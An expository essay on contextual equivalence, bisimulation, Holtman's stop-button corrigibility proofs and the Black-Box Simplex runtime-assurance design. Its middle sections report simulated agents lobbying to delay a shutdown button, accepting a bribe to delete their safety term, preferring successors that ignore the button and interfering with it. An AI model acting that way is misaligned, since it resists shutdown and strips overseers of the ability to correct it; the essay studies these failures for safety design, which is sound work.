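Programmers face the same problem whenever they replace one piece of code with another. Programming-language theory has a standard definition of when this is safe, called *contextual equivalence*, which goes back to Morris's late-1960s thesis, *Lambda Calculus Models of Programming Languages*. In *Equivalence in functional languages with effects*, Mason and Talcott credit Morris with an equivalence for the classical lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function, and Plotkin (1975) with extending these ideas to the version that evaluates arguments before passing them to a function.

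An exact definition needs a particular language. Pitts, in *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence*, uses PCFL, a toy language with numbers, truth values, functions, pairs and lists. A context $C[-]$ is now a program with a hole in it, and $C[M]$ is the program that results from putting the term $M$ in the hole. Write $C[M] \Downarrow c$ if this program runs to an end and returns the constant $c$. Two terms $M$ and $M'$ of the same type, with no free variables, are contextually equivalent if

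$$C[M] \Downarrow c \iff C[M'] \Downarrow c$$

for every context $C[-]$ that returns a number or a truth value, and for every constant $c$.

The restriction to numbers and truth values keeps the definition of equivalence from being circular. *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) notes that if a context could return a function, the functions returned by $C[M]$ and $C[M']$ would themselves have to be equivalent. The observations can be restricted further without changing the relation. *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024) requires only that $C[M]$ terminates exactly when $C[M']$ does. This is enough to detect different results. If some context returns 7 with $M$ and 8 with $M'$, a larger context can run it, stop if the answer is 7, and loop forever otherwise. The larger context then terminates with $M$ but not with $M'$.

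Contextual equivalence covers all four premises at once. Its definition specifies which results are observed, which determines what a specification may be about. It also specifies which contexts the language allows, which determines the interface. If the language included a stopwatch, the fast table and the slow simulation would not be contextually equivalent. The definition covers every allowed context, including those that supply unusual arguments or call the component many times.

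Repeated calls also make a difference in this theory. *On Equivalences, Metrics, and Polynomial Time* (2015) first defines equivalence using contexts that use the hole at most once. It then allows the hole inside a recursion, where the component may run many times. This gives a finer relation, which can distinguish programs that the first treats as equivalent. For programs that use chance, *On Feller Continuity and Full Abstraction* (2022) compares the entire distribution of outputs in every context. A context that calls a coin predictor twice and compares the answers would reveal the repeating predictor, because that predictor would change the context's output distribution.

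Contextually equivalent terms can be substituted for each other by definition, so the only thing left to prove is that the two terms are equivalent. A single context that gives different results refutes equivalence, but proving it seems to require checking infinitely many contexts. One way to avoid this is to show that each way of building a larger expression preserves the relation, as the induction for the substitution principle did. A relation with this property is a *congruence*. *Generative Unbinding of Names* (2008) defines contextual equivalence in terms of congruences, without mentioning holes.

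### Equal functions and equal programs

In mathematics, two functions with the same domain are equal if they give the same result for every argument. Whether the same is true of programs depends on the language. It is true in PCF, the simpler language from which PCFL comes. By Milner's Context Lemma, which Pitts quotes, two PCF functions are contextually equivalent if they return the same constants for all possible arguments. One can therefore prove that such functions are interchangeable by comparing their outputs, without considering contexts.

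The principle fails in ML, and Pitts gives two functions, $f$ and $g$, that show how. Each takes a memory cell as its argument and returns a memory cell. The function $f$ has two private cells, $a$ and $b$, and $g$ has two others, $c$ and $d$.

- Given the cell $a$, the function $f$ returns $b$. Given any other cell, it returns $a$.
- Given the cell $d$, the function $g$ returns $d$. Given any other cell, it returns $c$.

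At first sight, no program could tell $f$ and $g$ apart. Their cells are private, so a program can't pass one in as an argument, and every call to either function should return a private cell holding 0.

But a program can make a new cell $z$, apply the function to it, apply the function again to the result, and check whether the two results are the same cell. With $f$, the first result is $a$. The program now has $a$ and can pass it back in, which gives $b$, so the check returns "false". With $g$, the first result is $c$, and passing $c$ back in gives $c$ again, so the check returns "true".

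The informal argument was wrong because it considered only the inputs a program could have had before the first call, and the function's own output then became a new input. This matters for planning agents because they routinely reuse their predictions as inputs. To look two steps ahead, an agent predicts a state and then makes its next prediction from that state. Two predictors that agree on every observed state could still disagree on states that occur only in their predictions.

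Pitts reports that the mathematical principle holds for purely functional languages, in which a function has no memory cells to change. A perfect simulator is a mathematical function, so comparing it with another mathematical function is straightforward. If one of the two is instead a program with memory, the proof must also show that the program implements a function and that its memory never affects its answers.

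### Bisimulation

Components with memory have too many possible histories to check one by one. A *bisimulation* makes it possible to check single steps. Describe a component by its states and write $s \xrightarrow{\alpha} s'$ if it can move from state $s$ to state $s'$ in a step with the label $\alpha$. For a component that answers calls, the label consists of the input and the output. A relation $B$ between states is a bisimulation if, whenever $s \mathrel{B} t$, two conditions hold for every label $\alpha$:

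- if $s \xrightarrow{\alpha} s'$, then there is a $t'$ with $t \xrightarrow{\alpha} t'$ and $s' \mathrel{B} t'$;
- if $t \xrightarrow{\alpha} t'$, then there is an $s'$ with $s \xrightarrow{\alpha} s'$ and $s' \mathrel{B} t'$.

Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

The running totals from ML are an example. Two states are related when the first function's cell holds $n$ and the second's holds $-n$. Given an input $x$, the first function stores $n + x$ and returns it. The second stores $-n - x$ and returns the negative of that, which is also $n + x$. The labels match and the new states are again related, so the relation is a bisimulation. Both cells start at 0, which is its own negative, so the starting states are related and the functions give the same outputs for every history of inputs.

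If each state has exactly one output and one next state for every input, then bisimilarity and input-output equivalence are the same. If a component has several possible next states for the same input, bisimilarity may be stricter. Suppose there are two drinks machines. After a coin goes in, the first offers a choice of tea or coffee. The second selects one of the two unpredictably when the coin goes in, and offers only that drink. Both machines allow the same sequences, a coin followed by tea or a coin followed by coffee. But the second can reach a state in which only tea is available, and the first has no matching state after the coin, so the machines are not bisimilar.

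When steps have probabilities, the usual condition requires bisimilar states to have the same probability of moving, under each label, into each class of bisimilar states. The fresh and repeating coin predictors fail this condition because, after one flip, the repeating predictor is in a state where its next answer is certain, and the fresh predictor has no such state.

Park (1981), in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, developed a method of this kind from Milner's earlier notion of simulation to prove equivalences between languages of infinite sequences. Sangiorgi (2011), in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, finds that researchers in modal logic and set theory discovered bisimulation at about the same time as computer scientists.

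For PCFL, Pitts adapts the definition to terms. Related numbers and truth values must evaluate to the same constant, and related functions must give related results for every argument. Related pairs must have related components. Related lists must either both be empty or have related first elements and related remaining lists. Pitts proves that two terms are bisimilar in this sense exactly when they are contextually equivalent, so finding one bisimulation that relates two terms is enough to show that they are interchangeable in every program.

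One of his examples involves infinite lists. Let $\text{iterate}\,f\,x$ be the list $x, f(x), f(f(x)), \dots$, and let $\text{map}\,f$ apply $f$ to every element of a list. The claim is that

$$\text{map}\,f\,(\text{iterate}\,f\,x) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{iterate}\,f\,(f(x))$$

are equivalent. Both lists begin with $f(x)$. Take that element away, and what remains is equivalent to $\text{map}\,f\,(\text{iterate}\,f\,(f(x)))$ on one side and $\text{iterate}\,f\,(f(f(x)))$ on the other. This is the original pair again, with $f(x)$ in place of $x$. Relating the two lists for every possible $x$ therefore gives the required bisimulation, and one check of a single step covers the whole of both lists, although neither ever ends.

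## A stop-button proof worked step by step

Holtman's stop-button theorem also shows that an agent whose rewards change when somebody presses the button behaves the same way as an agent whose rewards never change. The proof replaces terms with equal terms, so a reader can check which assumption allows each replacement.

### A reward function inside the world

Equations (1) and (2) describe an agent whose reward function nothing can alter. A real agent would store its reward function in hardware, where the agent itself, a person or an accident might change it. Holtman therefore splits each world state into two parts and writes it $rx$. Here $r$ is the reward function in the agent's computing core and $x$ is the rest of the world. The next state is $sy$, and $s$ differs from $r$ if something has changed the function in the meantime. The agent acts on whatever function it finds in the current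 state:

$$\pi^*(rx) = \operatorname*{pickargmax}_{a \in A} \sum_{sy \in W} p(rx, a, sy)\,\bigl(r(rx, sy) + \gamma V(r, sy)\bigr)$$

$$V(r_c, rx) = \sum_{sy \in W} p(rx, \pi^*(rx), sy)\,\bigl(r_c(rx, sy) + \gamma V(r_c, sy)\bigr)$$

The value function now has two inputs. The function $r_c$ scores the results and stays the same throughout the calculation, while the actions depend on whichever function is in the core at each step. The agent can therefore predict what a successor with different rewards would do and score the result by its own current rewards.

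Holtman takes this construction from Everitt and colleagues (2016), who call such an agent realistic. In *New paper*, the forum thread announcing his results, he contrasts realistic agents with the two other types they describe. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever function it will have by then, so it would gain by giving itself a function that returns huge numbers for anything. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function but does not foresee that a new function would change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent has an incentive to keep its reward function equivalent to the present one.

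The incentive applies only to changes that affect behaviour. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent can change the pre-press reward for an electric car from 1 to another value. It is indifferent to changing the value to 0.5 or 1.5, because its successor would build petrol cars anyway, but it will not change it to 2 or more.

### The balancing term

Let $R_N$ be the car factory's ordinary reward function and $R_S$ the one that applies after the button press. Holtman combines them into a single function:

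$$R(rx, sy) = \begin{cases} R'_N(rx, sy) & \text{before the press} \\ R_S(rx, sy) + f_c(rx) & \text{in the first step after the press} \\ R_S(rx, sy) & \text{in all later steps} \end{cases}$$

The pre-press function $R'_N$ is $R_N$ plus a penalty $g_c$. The penalty is −10,000 in any step that starts from a state where an agent with the rewards $R_S$ could expect a total reward below a threshold, which Holtman sets at 5. The penalty is zero as long as the electric-car line works, so the agent has a reason to keep the line in working order.

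The balancing term is

$$f_c(rx) = V(R'_N, R'_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x)$$

Both values start from the world $x$ just after the press. The first is what an agent would earn if its core held $R'_N$ and it carried on as before, and the second is what an agent would earn if its core held $R_S$. The function $r$ actually in the core does not appear on the right-hand side.

Suppose people press the button after step 6, with 19 steps left. Carrying on with petrol cars would be worth 173.0 at that moment, and electric cars are worth 86.5, so the balancing term is the difference, 86.5. The agent builds electric cars and gets 173.0 in total, including the balancing term. The next table repeats the calculation for other press times, discounting everything to the first step and assuming no lobbying.

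| Press | Rewards before the press | Rewards after the press | Balancing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 185.6 |
| After step 6 | 93.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 185.6 |
| After step 12 | 143.5 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 185.6 |
| Never | 185.6 | 0 | 0 | 185.6 |

The entries are rounded. The total is the same no matter when the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by changing the timing, and each lobbying action still means one fewer car.

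Holtman simulated both agents at lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0. The uncorrected agent lobbied to delay or prevent the button press at every level. The corrected agent produced the same trace every time, `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee`, with no lobbying in either direction.

This indifference leads the agent to invest badly. In one simulation, it can stop production for a step to double the output of the petrol line. It does so even in step 6, just before the press, and never uses the improvement. In another, it can give up step 3's production to raise the electric line's output from 10 cars to 15. It declines, however many electric cars it would build after the press, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Holtman adds in *New paper* that such an agent also has no reason to find out why people might want to press the button.

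### Three constraints

The simulations cover only a few small worlds. To prove the result for a large class of worlds, Holtman assumes three things about the agent and its surroundings. $K(x)$ is the set of actions that are certain to leave the core's reward function unchanged, whichever function it is.

**C1** is about the agent's choices. For every $x$, and for $r$ equal to $R$, $R'_N$ or $R_S$,

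$$\pi^*(rx) \in K(x)$$

An agent with any of these three functions always chooses an action that preserves it. (The agent in the proof prefers such an action when several are equally good.)

**C2** requires rewards to depend only on what happens in the rest of the world, not on which function is in the core. Let $R_X$ be any one of the three functions. For all $x$ and $y$, $R_X(rx, ry)$ must have the same value whether $r$ is $R$, $R'_N$ or $R_S$. A bonus of 5 for having $R$ in the core would violate C2. All of Holtman's reward functions satisfy it.

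**C3**, the condition on physics, requires that for all $x$, $y$ and $a$, the probability $p(rx, a, ry)$ stays the same when one of the three functions replaces another as $r$. An action therefore has the same consequences whichever function is in the core. C3 allows people to respond to anything the agent does, but a machine that read the agent's core and acted on its contents would violate C3 and could give the agent an incentive to lobby.

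### After the press

Suppose somebody pressed the button at an earlier step. The claim is that the agent with $R$ now takes the same action as an agent with $R_S$.

By C1, the chosen action is in $K(x)$, so the proof can restrict the choice to $K(x)$ without changing the result. For actions in this set the next state always has the form $Ry$, and the terms with a different function are zero. This leaves a shorter sum over $y$ alone. For every action $a$ in $K(x)$:

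$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{y} p(Rx, a, Ry)\,\bigl(R(Rx, Ry) + \gamma V(R, Ry)\bigr) \\
&= \sum_{y} p(R_S x, a, R_S y)\,\bigl(R(Rx, Ry) + \gamma V(R, Ry)\bigr) && \text{by C3} \\
&= \sum_{y} p(R_S x, a, R_S y)\,\bigl(R_S(Rx, Ry) + \gamma V(R, Ry)\bigr) && \text{by the definition of } R \\
&= \sum_{y} p(R_S x, a, R_S y)\,\bigl(R_S(R_S x, R_S y) + \gamma V(R, Ry)\bigr) && \text{by C2} \\
&= \sum_{y} p(R_S x, a, R_S y)\,\bigl(R_S(R_S x, R_S y) + \gamma V(R_S, R_S y)\bigr) && \text{by repeating the steps}
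\end{aligned}$$

The last line expands $V(R, Ry)$ into later states and makes the same replacements there. This works because each state contains a record of the past, so the button still counts as pressed in every later state. If the agent runs forever, this step also needs the limit argument for value functions.

The result is the total that an agent with $R_S$ assigns to the same action. The two agents therefore have the same totals for every action in $K(x)$ and break ties by the same fixed rule, so they choose the same action. By C1 again, the action that the agent with $R_S$ would choose from the whole of $A$ is also in $K(x)$, which completes the proof:

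$$\pi^*(Rx) = \pi^*(R_S x)$$

The restriction to $K(x)$ repairs a small gap in Holtman's version, which keeps all actions and deletes every term in which the reward function changes. C1 justifies the deletion only for the action the agent chooses. Suppose the best action preserves the reward function and has a total of −5, while another action is certain to change it and has a total of −8. The agent takes the action worth −5, as C1 requires. But deleting the terms with a changed function leaves the other action with an empty sum, which is 0, so maximizing the shortened formula would select that action. Restricting the choice to $K(x)$ prevents this, and $K(x)$ is the same set for all the agents in the proof.

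In the first step after the press, the reward also includes $f_c(Rx)$. This term depends on neither the action nor the next state, and the probabilities for each action in $K(x)$ sum to 1, so it adds the same amount to every total. In the car factory, it adds 86.5 to each. The best action therefore stays the same, and the rest of the proof is as before.

The balancing term does affect how much the agent expects in total at the moment of the press. By the replacements just made, the agent's rewards under $R_S$ are worth $V(R_S, R_S x)$. Adding the balancing term gives

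$$V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x) = V(R'_N, R'_N x) \tag{3}$$

### Before the press

While nobody has pressed the button, the agent with $R$ should act like an agent that has only $R'_N$. The proof again restricts the choice by C1 and expands the formula for the agent's choice, but it stops expanding along each possible future at the moment of the press. Futures without a press go on expanding. The expanded formula then contains three kinds of terms that mention $R$:

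| Term | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $p(Rx, a, Ry)$ | $p(R'_N x, a, R'_N y)$ | C3 |
| $R(Rx, Ry)$ before the press | $R'_N(R'_N x, R'_N y)$ | Definition of $R$, then C2 |
| $V(R, Rx)$ at the press | $V(R'_N, R'_N x)$ | Equation (3) |

After these replacements, the formula is the same as for an agent with $R'_N$, and the fixed tie-breaking rule again gives the same action. The balancing term is needed only for equation (3). Without it, the value at the press would be $V(R_S, R_S x)$, which in the car factory is 86.5 instead of 173.0, and the agent would have a reason to delay the press.

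The predictor appears in both proofs only as $p$ with some arguments, so the substitution principle applies to it.

### The Weasel and the Cat

Holtman considers some form of constraint C1 unavoidable, and his imaginary animals show two ways it can fail. The Unstoppable Weasel scrambles the agent's reward function whatever the agent does. In a world with the Weasel, $K(x)$ is empty, so the agent has no action that satisfies C1.

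Just before step 3, the Bribal Cat appears and offers to create some extra petrol cars if the agent deletes the balancing term from its own reward function. In a simulation with a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refused four cars but accepted six. Its successor, which had no balancing term, then lobbied to delay the button press.

A hand calculation gives the same threshold. The present agent is indifferent to when the button is pressed, so the only loss it expects is the production its successor will divert to lobbying. Seven lobbying steps lose 2 each, or about 9.4 in total when discounted to step 3. Four petrol cars are worth 8, which is less than that loss, and six are worth 12, which is more. The agent gives up its safety mechanism for six extra cars because its reward function counts cars and has no separate term for the mechanism.

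The Cat can also affect what the agent does before the offer. At a lobbying power of 1.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press for its first two steps and then took the bribe. The press came at the end of step 3, so the successor could no longer delay it.

Holtman makes the agent require more cars by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any step in which the reward function changes. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. He warns that a much larger penalty would make the agent devote many resources to protection against unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and would also make it easier to blackmail. Someone who threatened to change its reward function unless it handed over two cars would get them, even if the threat was not very credible.

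### What the theorem leaves to design

The two results establish the first and fifth of Soares and colleagues' requirements, with the penalty $g_c$ as a permitted exception to the fifth. They do not by themselves establish the second and third, which forbid any incentive to prevent or cause a button press. Before the press, the agent does whatever an agent with $R'_N$ would do, and that agent might have an incentive to interfere with the button. When Holtman made pressing or disabling the button increase that step's car production by 1%, the agent did one or the other.

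He therefore relies on engineering to discourage interference. In one design, a remote centre regularly sends the agent signed messages permitting it to keep using $R_N$, and the agent treats silence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from the centre. The designers could also add a penalty to $R_N$ for any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's core and receiver, although the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

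Part of the fourth requirement is also open. Suppose the agent builds a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. $R_S$ counts complete cars, so engines that the sub-agent makes after the press don't lower the main agent's reward, and $R_S$ gives the main agent no incentive to include a stop function. Holtman expects capable agents to have other reasons to include one, and suggests that society could make stoppable components the cheapest on the market. He also considers a penalty for unstoppable sub-agents, but it would need exact definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped". For example, if the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars, it is unclear whether stopping means ending the subsidy or closing the club.

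### A successor that ignores the button

johnswentworth (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, suggests an agent made of two subagents that can veto each other's plans. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, one reader points to Holtman's paper as an existing solution, and a critic replies that it basically doesn't work. Before the press, the critic argues, the agent acts as if it will go on maximising its ordinary rewards indefinitely, so it will prefer successors that do the same.

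The critic offers a test case. At the start, the agent must build one of two machines, and it has no further choices. Both machines make one petrol car per step. One ignores the button, and the other switches to electric cars when somebody presses it. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an endless future and the penalty $g_c$ left out, the values at the moment of the press are:

| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that switches |
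|---|---|---|
| $V(R_S, R_S x)$ | −20 | 10 |
| $V(R'_N, R'_N x)$ | 20 | 10 |
| Balancing term | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

The critic is right about this agent. It strictly prefers the machine that ignores the button, and the balancing term fully compensates it for the unwanted petrol cars.

A defender of Holtman correctly replies that the agent is indifferent, and cites a simulation in the paper where the agent can build either a stoppable or an unstoppable sub-agent. But the stoppable sub-agent responds to a signal from the main agent, not to the button itself. In the imagined future behind $V(R'_N, R'_N x)$, the main agent has no reason to send that signal, so both sub-agents keep making petrol cars and have the same value.

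In the test case, the preference does not survive the penalty $g_c$, although the critic expects it to, with less confidence. An agent with $R_S$ could expect only −20 from the machine that ignores the button, which is below the threshold of 5, so the penalty applies in every step. With the other machine, the penalty stops once somebody presses the button. But the penalty depends only on the total. Suppose the agent also runs a factory that can make ten electric cars, worth 100 together, in each step after the press. With the machine that ignores the button, the total is still 80, so there is no penalty and the agent again prefers that machine.

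None of this violates C1. Building either machine leaves the reward function in the agent's core unchanged, and the machines respond to the button, so C2 and C3 can hold as well. The theorem therefore applies, and the agent makes the unwanted choice because it acts like one with $R'_N$, as the theorem concludes. The example counts against Holtman's claim to meet the fourth requirement, but not against his proof.

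A "successor" can also be the same agent with a new reward function. If every available action replaced the reward function, C1 would fail and the theorem would not apply. But suppose the agent in the car factory can either keep $R$ or replace it with $R'_N$, which ignores the button. After a press at the end of step 6, the successor with $R'_N$ would go on making petrol cars, which is worth −173.0 under $R_S$. The balancing term adds 86.5, for a total of −86.5. Keeping $R$ is worth 173.0, so the agent keeps it.

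The two cases differ because of where the change is. A machine is part of $x$, so it affects both values in the balancing term, and the harm it does after the press cancels out. A changed reward function is in the core, and the balancing term replaces whatever reward function is there with $R'_N$ and $R_S$, so the harm doesn't cancel. Holtman uses this difference to prove that the agent protects $R_S$ from changes that affect behaviour, as long as there is some chance of a press. The proof is correct for changes to the reward function, although the critic suspected that it overlooked the cancellation.

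### From one press to many updates

The stop button allows one correction, which the designers must write into $R_S$ before they start the agent. Holtman's 2020 paper replaces the button with an input terminal where people can upload a new reward function, called the payload, as often as they like. A fixed container function calculates the agent's actual reward from the current payload.

Write a state as $ijx$, where $i$ is the current payload, $j$ is the payload one step earlier and $x$ is the rest of the world. Let $V_i$ be the value function of an agent that keeps the payload $i$ forever. The container function is

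$$R_{sl}(ijx, i'j'x') = i(x, x') + V_j(ijx) - V_i(ijx)$$

The last two terms are the balancing term, which is zero unless the payload has just changed. The terminal must keep the record correctly, so that $j' = i$ at every step. (Holtman calls this condition C1, but it is different from C1 in the 2019 paper.) Under this condition he proves safety property S1:

$$\pi^*_{sl}(ijx) = \pi^*_i(ijx)$$

The agent always takes the action that would be best if the current payload never changed.

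A short argument shows why, if rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The claim is that $V_{sl}(ijx) = V_j(ijx)$ in every state. The value equation for the agent is

$$V_{sl}(ijx) = V_j(ijx) - V_i(ijx) + \max_{a \in A} \sum_{i'j'x'} p(ijx, a, i'j'x')\,\bigl(i(x, x') + \gamma V_{sl}(i'j'x')\bigr)$$

If the claim holds for the next state, then $V_{sl}(i'j'x') = V_{j'}(i'j'x')$, and because $j' = i$, this equals $V_i(i'j'x')$. The maximum is then $V_i(ijx)$, which cancels with the term before it and leaves $V_j(ijx)$. The claim therefore solves the value equation, which has only one solution under these conditions. The maximizing action is the one an agent with payload $i$ would take, which is S1 if both agents break ties the same way.

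The 2020 proof is simpler partly because it treats the container function as fixed and relies on the 2019 paper for the argument that an agent would protect that function. A second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads. S2 requires a further condition that isolates the terminal, which Holtman admits is surprisingly hard to word unambiguously.

In the car factory, the agent with the balancing term never lobbied, whatever its lobbying power. But S1 also means it carries out bad updates. If people change their minds about global warming and upload the old rewards, the agent goes back to making petrol cars.

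### Formal properties and corrigibility

Some critics doubt that properties like these should be called "corrigibility". One objects on a forum that Holtman calls an agent corrigible when it only satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Holtman broadly agrees. He uses the word for the listed requirements, under stated conditions, and aims to reduce risk because nobody can eliminate it. In his design, a falling rock that hits the button also stops the agent. He prefers an occasional accidental stop to trusting a learned system to tell rocks from people in an emergency.

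A commenter on *New paper* points out that an agent indifferent to the button could still find other ways to influence people into giving it more reward. Holtman agrees, and the hobby club is a harmless example. He sees the button as a way to correct harmful influence once people notice it, without the agent resisting. This is a reasonable defence of the button as one safety layer among several, but it depends on people noticing in time, which none of his proofs cover.

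Later definitions include more of what the critics want. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define "shutdown instructability" and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, continued human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority, including ones for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch and telling the truth. The agent therefore maximises access to the switch as one of its goals, whereas Holtman leaves access to the hardware around the button and any rules the designers add to $R_N$.

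## What the shortcut gains in formal verification

Holtman proved his theorems by hand. Engineers who want a computer to do such work often use a *model checker*, a program that goes through every state a model can reach and checks each one against the specification. This is practical only if there aren't too many states, and a single complicated component can add too many.

### Fewer states to check

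Take a controller with 10 bits of memory, joined to a component with 30 bits. The controller has 1,024 possible states and the component about 1.07 billion. Together they have

$$2^{10} \times 2^{30} = 2^{40} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

states, or about 1.1 trillion. If a one-bit description can replace the component, the model has only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. At a million states a second, a checker would need almost 13 days for the first model and two milliseconds for the second. (The gap is often smaller in practice, because many joint states are unreachable and good checkers handle whole groups of states at once.)

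Whether one bit is enough to model a component depends on what the component outputs. Suppose it counts the cars leaving a factory, restarts from 0 after $2^{30}$ cars, and outputs only whether the count is even or odd. A single bit that flips with every car gives the same outputs. The proof relates each count to its remainder after division by 2. Every car flips both the remainder and the bit, including the car that restarts the counter, since $2^{30}$ is even. The relation is therefore a bisimulation, and proving this doesn't require checking the billion states one by one.

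Now suppose the component outputs whether the count has reached a million yet. One bit can't reproduce this exactly, because it can't store the count. An engineer can still use a one-bit model that may switch from "not yet" to "reached" at any car. This model allows every output sequence the real counter produces, along with many it never produces. If the controller is safe in all of them, it is safe with the real counter. But the model also allows the switch never to happen, so the engineer can't use it to prove that the controller will eventually stop the line for maintenance.

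A proof that uses the even-or-odd bit also covers any machine shown to give the same outputs, whether it is a 64-bit counter or a mechanical wheel with two positions. Holtman's proof likewise covers any predictor that meets the proof's assumption, although showing that a neural network meets it may well be harder than the proof itself.

### Contracts between components

Separate teams can also verify separate parts of a system. An *assume-guarantee contract* states the assumptions about a component's surroundings and the properties the component is guaranteed to have as long as those assumptions hold.

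Suppose the car factory has a paint oven that must stay below 200 °C. One team builds the thermometer and another builds the controller, which takes a reading once a second and switches the heater off whenever the reading is 190 °C or more.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | The oven is below 200 °C | The reading is within 2 degrees of the true temperature |
| Controller | The reading is within 2 degrees, and the oven warms by at most 5 degrees a second with the heater on and not at all with it off | The oven stays below 200 °C |

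The controller's team can prove its guarantee without knowing how the thermometer works. If the heater is on, the last reading was below 190, so the oven was below 192 and will be below 197 a second later. If the heater is off, the temperature doesn't rise.

The two contracts depend on each other, since the thermometer is accurate only in an oven below 200 °C, and the oven stays below 200 °C only if the thermometer is accurate. Because of the one-second delay, both guarantees can still be proved by induction. The oven starts at 20 °C, so the first reading is accurate, which keeps the oven below 200 °C until the second reading, and so on. Without a delay, the argument can fail. For example, if two components instantly copy each other's output, each guarantees a 0 if the other outputs 0, but both can still output 1.

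The controller's team has assumed that the thermometer is accurate, so the thermometer's team has to prove it. Whoever built the oven has to prove the limit on how fast it warms. If the thermometer is accurate only to within 6 degrees, the oven could be just under 196 when the reading is just under 190, and just under 201 a second later. The controller's proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to this oven because its assumption about the thermometer would be false.

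Holtman's theorem can be read as such a contract. It guarantees certain actions if the predictor's outputs are right, and whoever eventually builds the predictor will have to show that they are. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) expects contracts to become a general requirement for AI agents, whereas interfaces between conventional programs have mostly relied on protocols, the rules for exchanging messages.

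### Refinement

A contract usually leaves some freedom. Any thermometer accurate to within 2 degrees will do, and two such thermometers need not be input-output equivalent. The relation that fits this case is *refinement*: an implementation refines a specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. A behaviour here is one complete run, with all its inputs and outputs. Write $B(I)$ for the set of behaviours of the implementation and $B(S)$ for the set that the specification allows. Refinement then means

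$$B(I) \subseteq B(S)$$

The counter that outputs whether it has reached a million refines the one-bit model that may switch at any time.

Refinement preserves every property that one can judge from a single run. If the oven never reaches 200 °C in any run in $B(S)$, then it never does in any run in $B(I)$, because each run in $B(I)$ is also in $B(S)$. An engineer can therefore prove such a property once, for the specification, and know that it holds for every implementation that refines the specification.

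This doesn't work for secrecy. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes an output bit, and the specification allows either output whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret meets this specification, but it reveals the secret.

| Secret | Output | Allowed by the specification | Possible in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
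| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The program refines the specification, since the specification allows both of the program's behaviours. Somebody who sees a 1 and knows only the specification can't tell what the secret is, because either secret is compatible with that output, but somebody who knows the program can work out the secret from the output.

No single run shows the leak. A program that outputs a coin flip regardless of the secret would also output 1 half the time when the secret is 1. Secrecy depends on whether output 1 is also possible when the secret is 0, and refinement allows a programmer to remove that possibility. This makes secrecy a *hyperproperty*, a property of a whole set of runs. To protect the secret, a designer could require the output to have the same probability distribution for both values of the secret, but would have to prove this for the program itself. Substituting an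 input-output equivalent program is safe here, because equivalence preserves the output distribution for each secret.

### Black-Box Simplex

Contracts don't help much if nobody can verify a component, as is often the case with a neural network, but engineers can still check its outputs while it runs. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an unverified *advanced controller* runs a machine until a *decision module* detects danger and switches control to a simpler, verified *baseline controller*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines this architecture with assume-guarantee contracts, so that each part of a larger system can have its own checks.

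Proving that a baseline controller is safe from every state it might inherit can be very difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof. In their version both controllers are black boxes, and each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds a backup plan to it. For a self-driving car, this might be to pull over and stop.
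3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the machine would stay safe throughout, and forever after if it kept repeating the last command.
4. If the decision module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one. If it rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the old one. Either way, the machine carries out the next command of the stored sequence.

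The safety proof is a short induction. At the start, the decision module holds a sequence that is safe forever, such as "all aircraft fly in clockwise circles". It replaces this only with another sequence that is safe forever, and if the machine carries out the first command of such a sequence, the rest is still safe from the new state. The machine is therefore safe at every step. The proof assumes nothing about either controller, so it holds even if they are badly trained or malicious. It does assume that the decision module never accepts an unsafe sequence, which requires the module's model to cover everything the machine might do.

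A decision module that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem. The paper therefore proves a second theorem, called transparency, which guarantees that the advanced controller's commands always go through if three conditions hold. Each command must leave some safe way to continue, the baseline controller must find a safe continuation whenever there is one, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence.

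In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that all head for the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller consists of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system. The networks are an inexact compression of the original system's look-up table, which took up hundreds of gigabytes, so they aren't equivalent to it. The original system's designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft. The next table gives the closest distance between any two aircraft, first with the networks alone and then with the runtime check set to keep them 1,500 feet apart.

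| Aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
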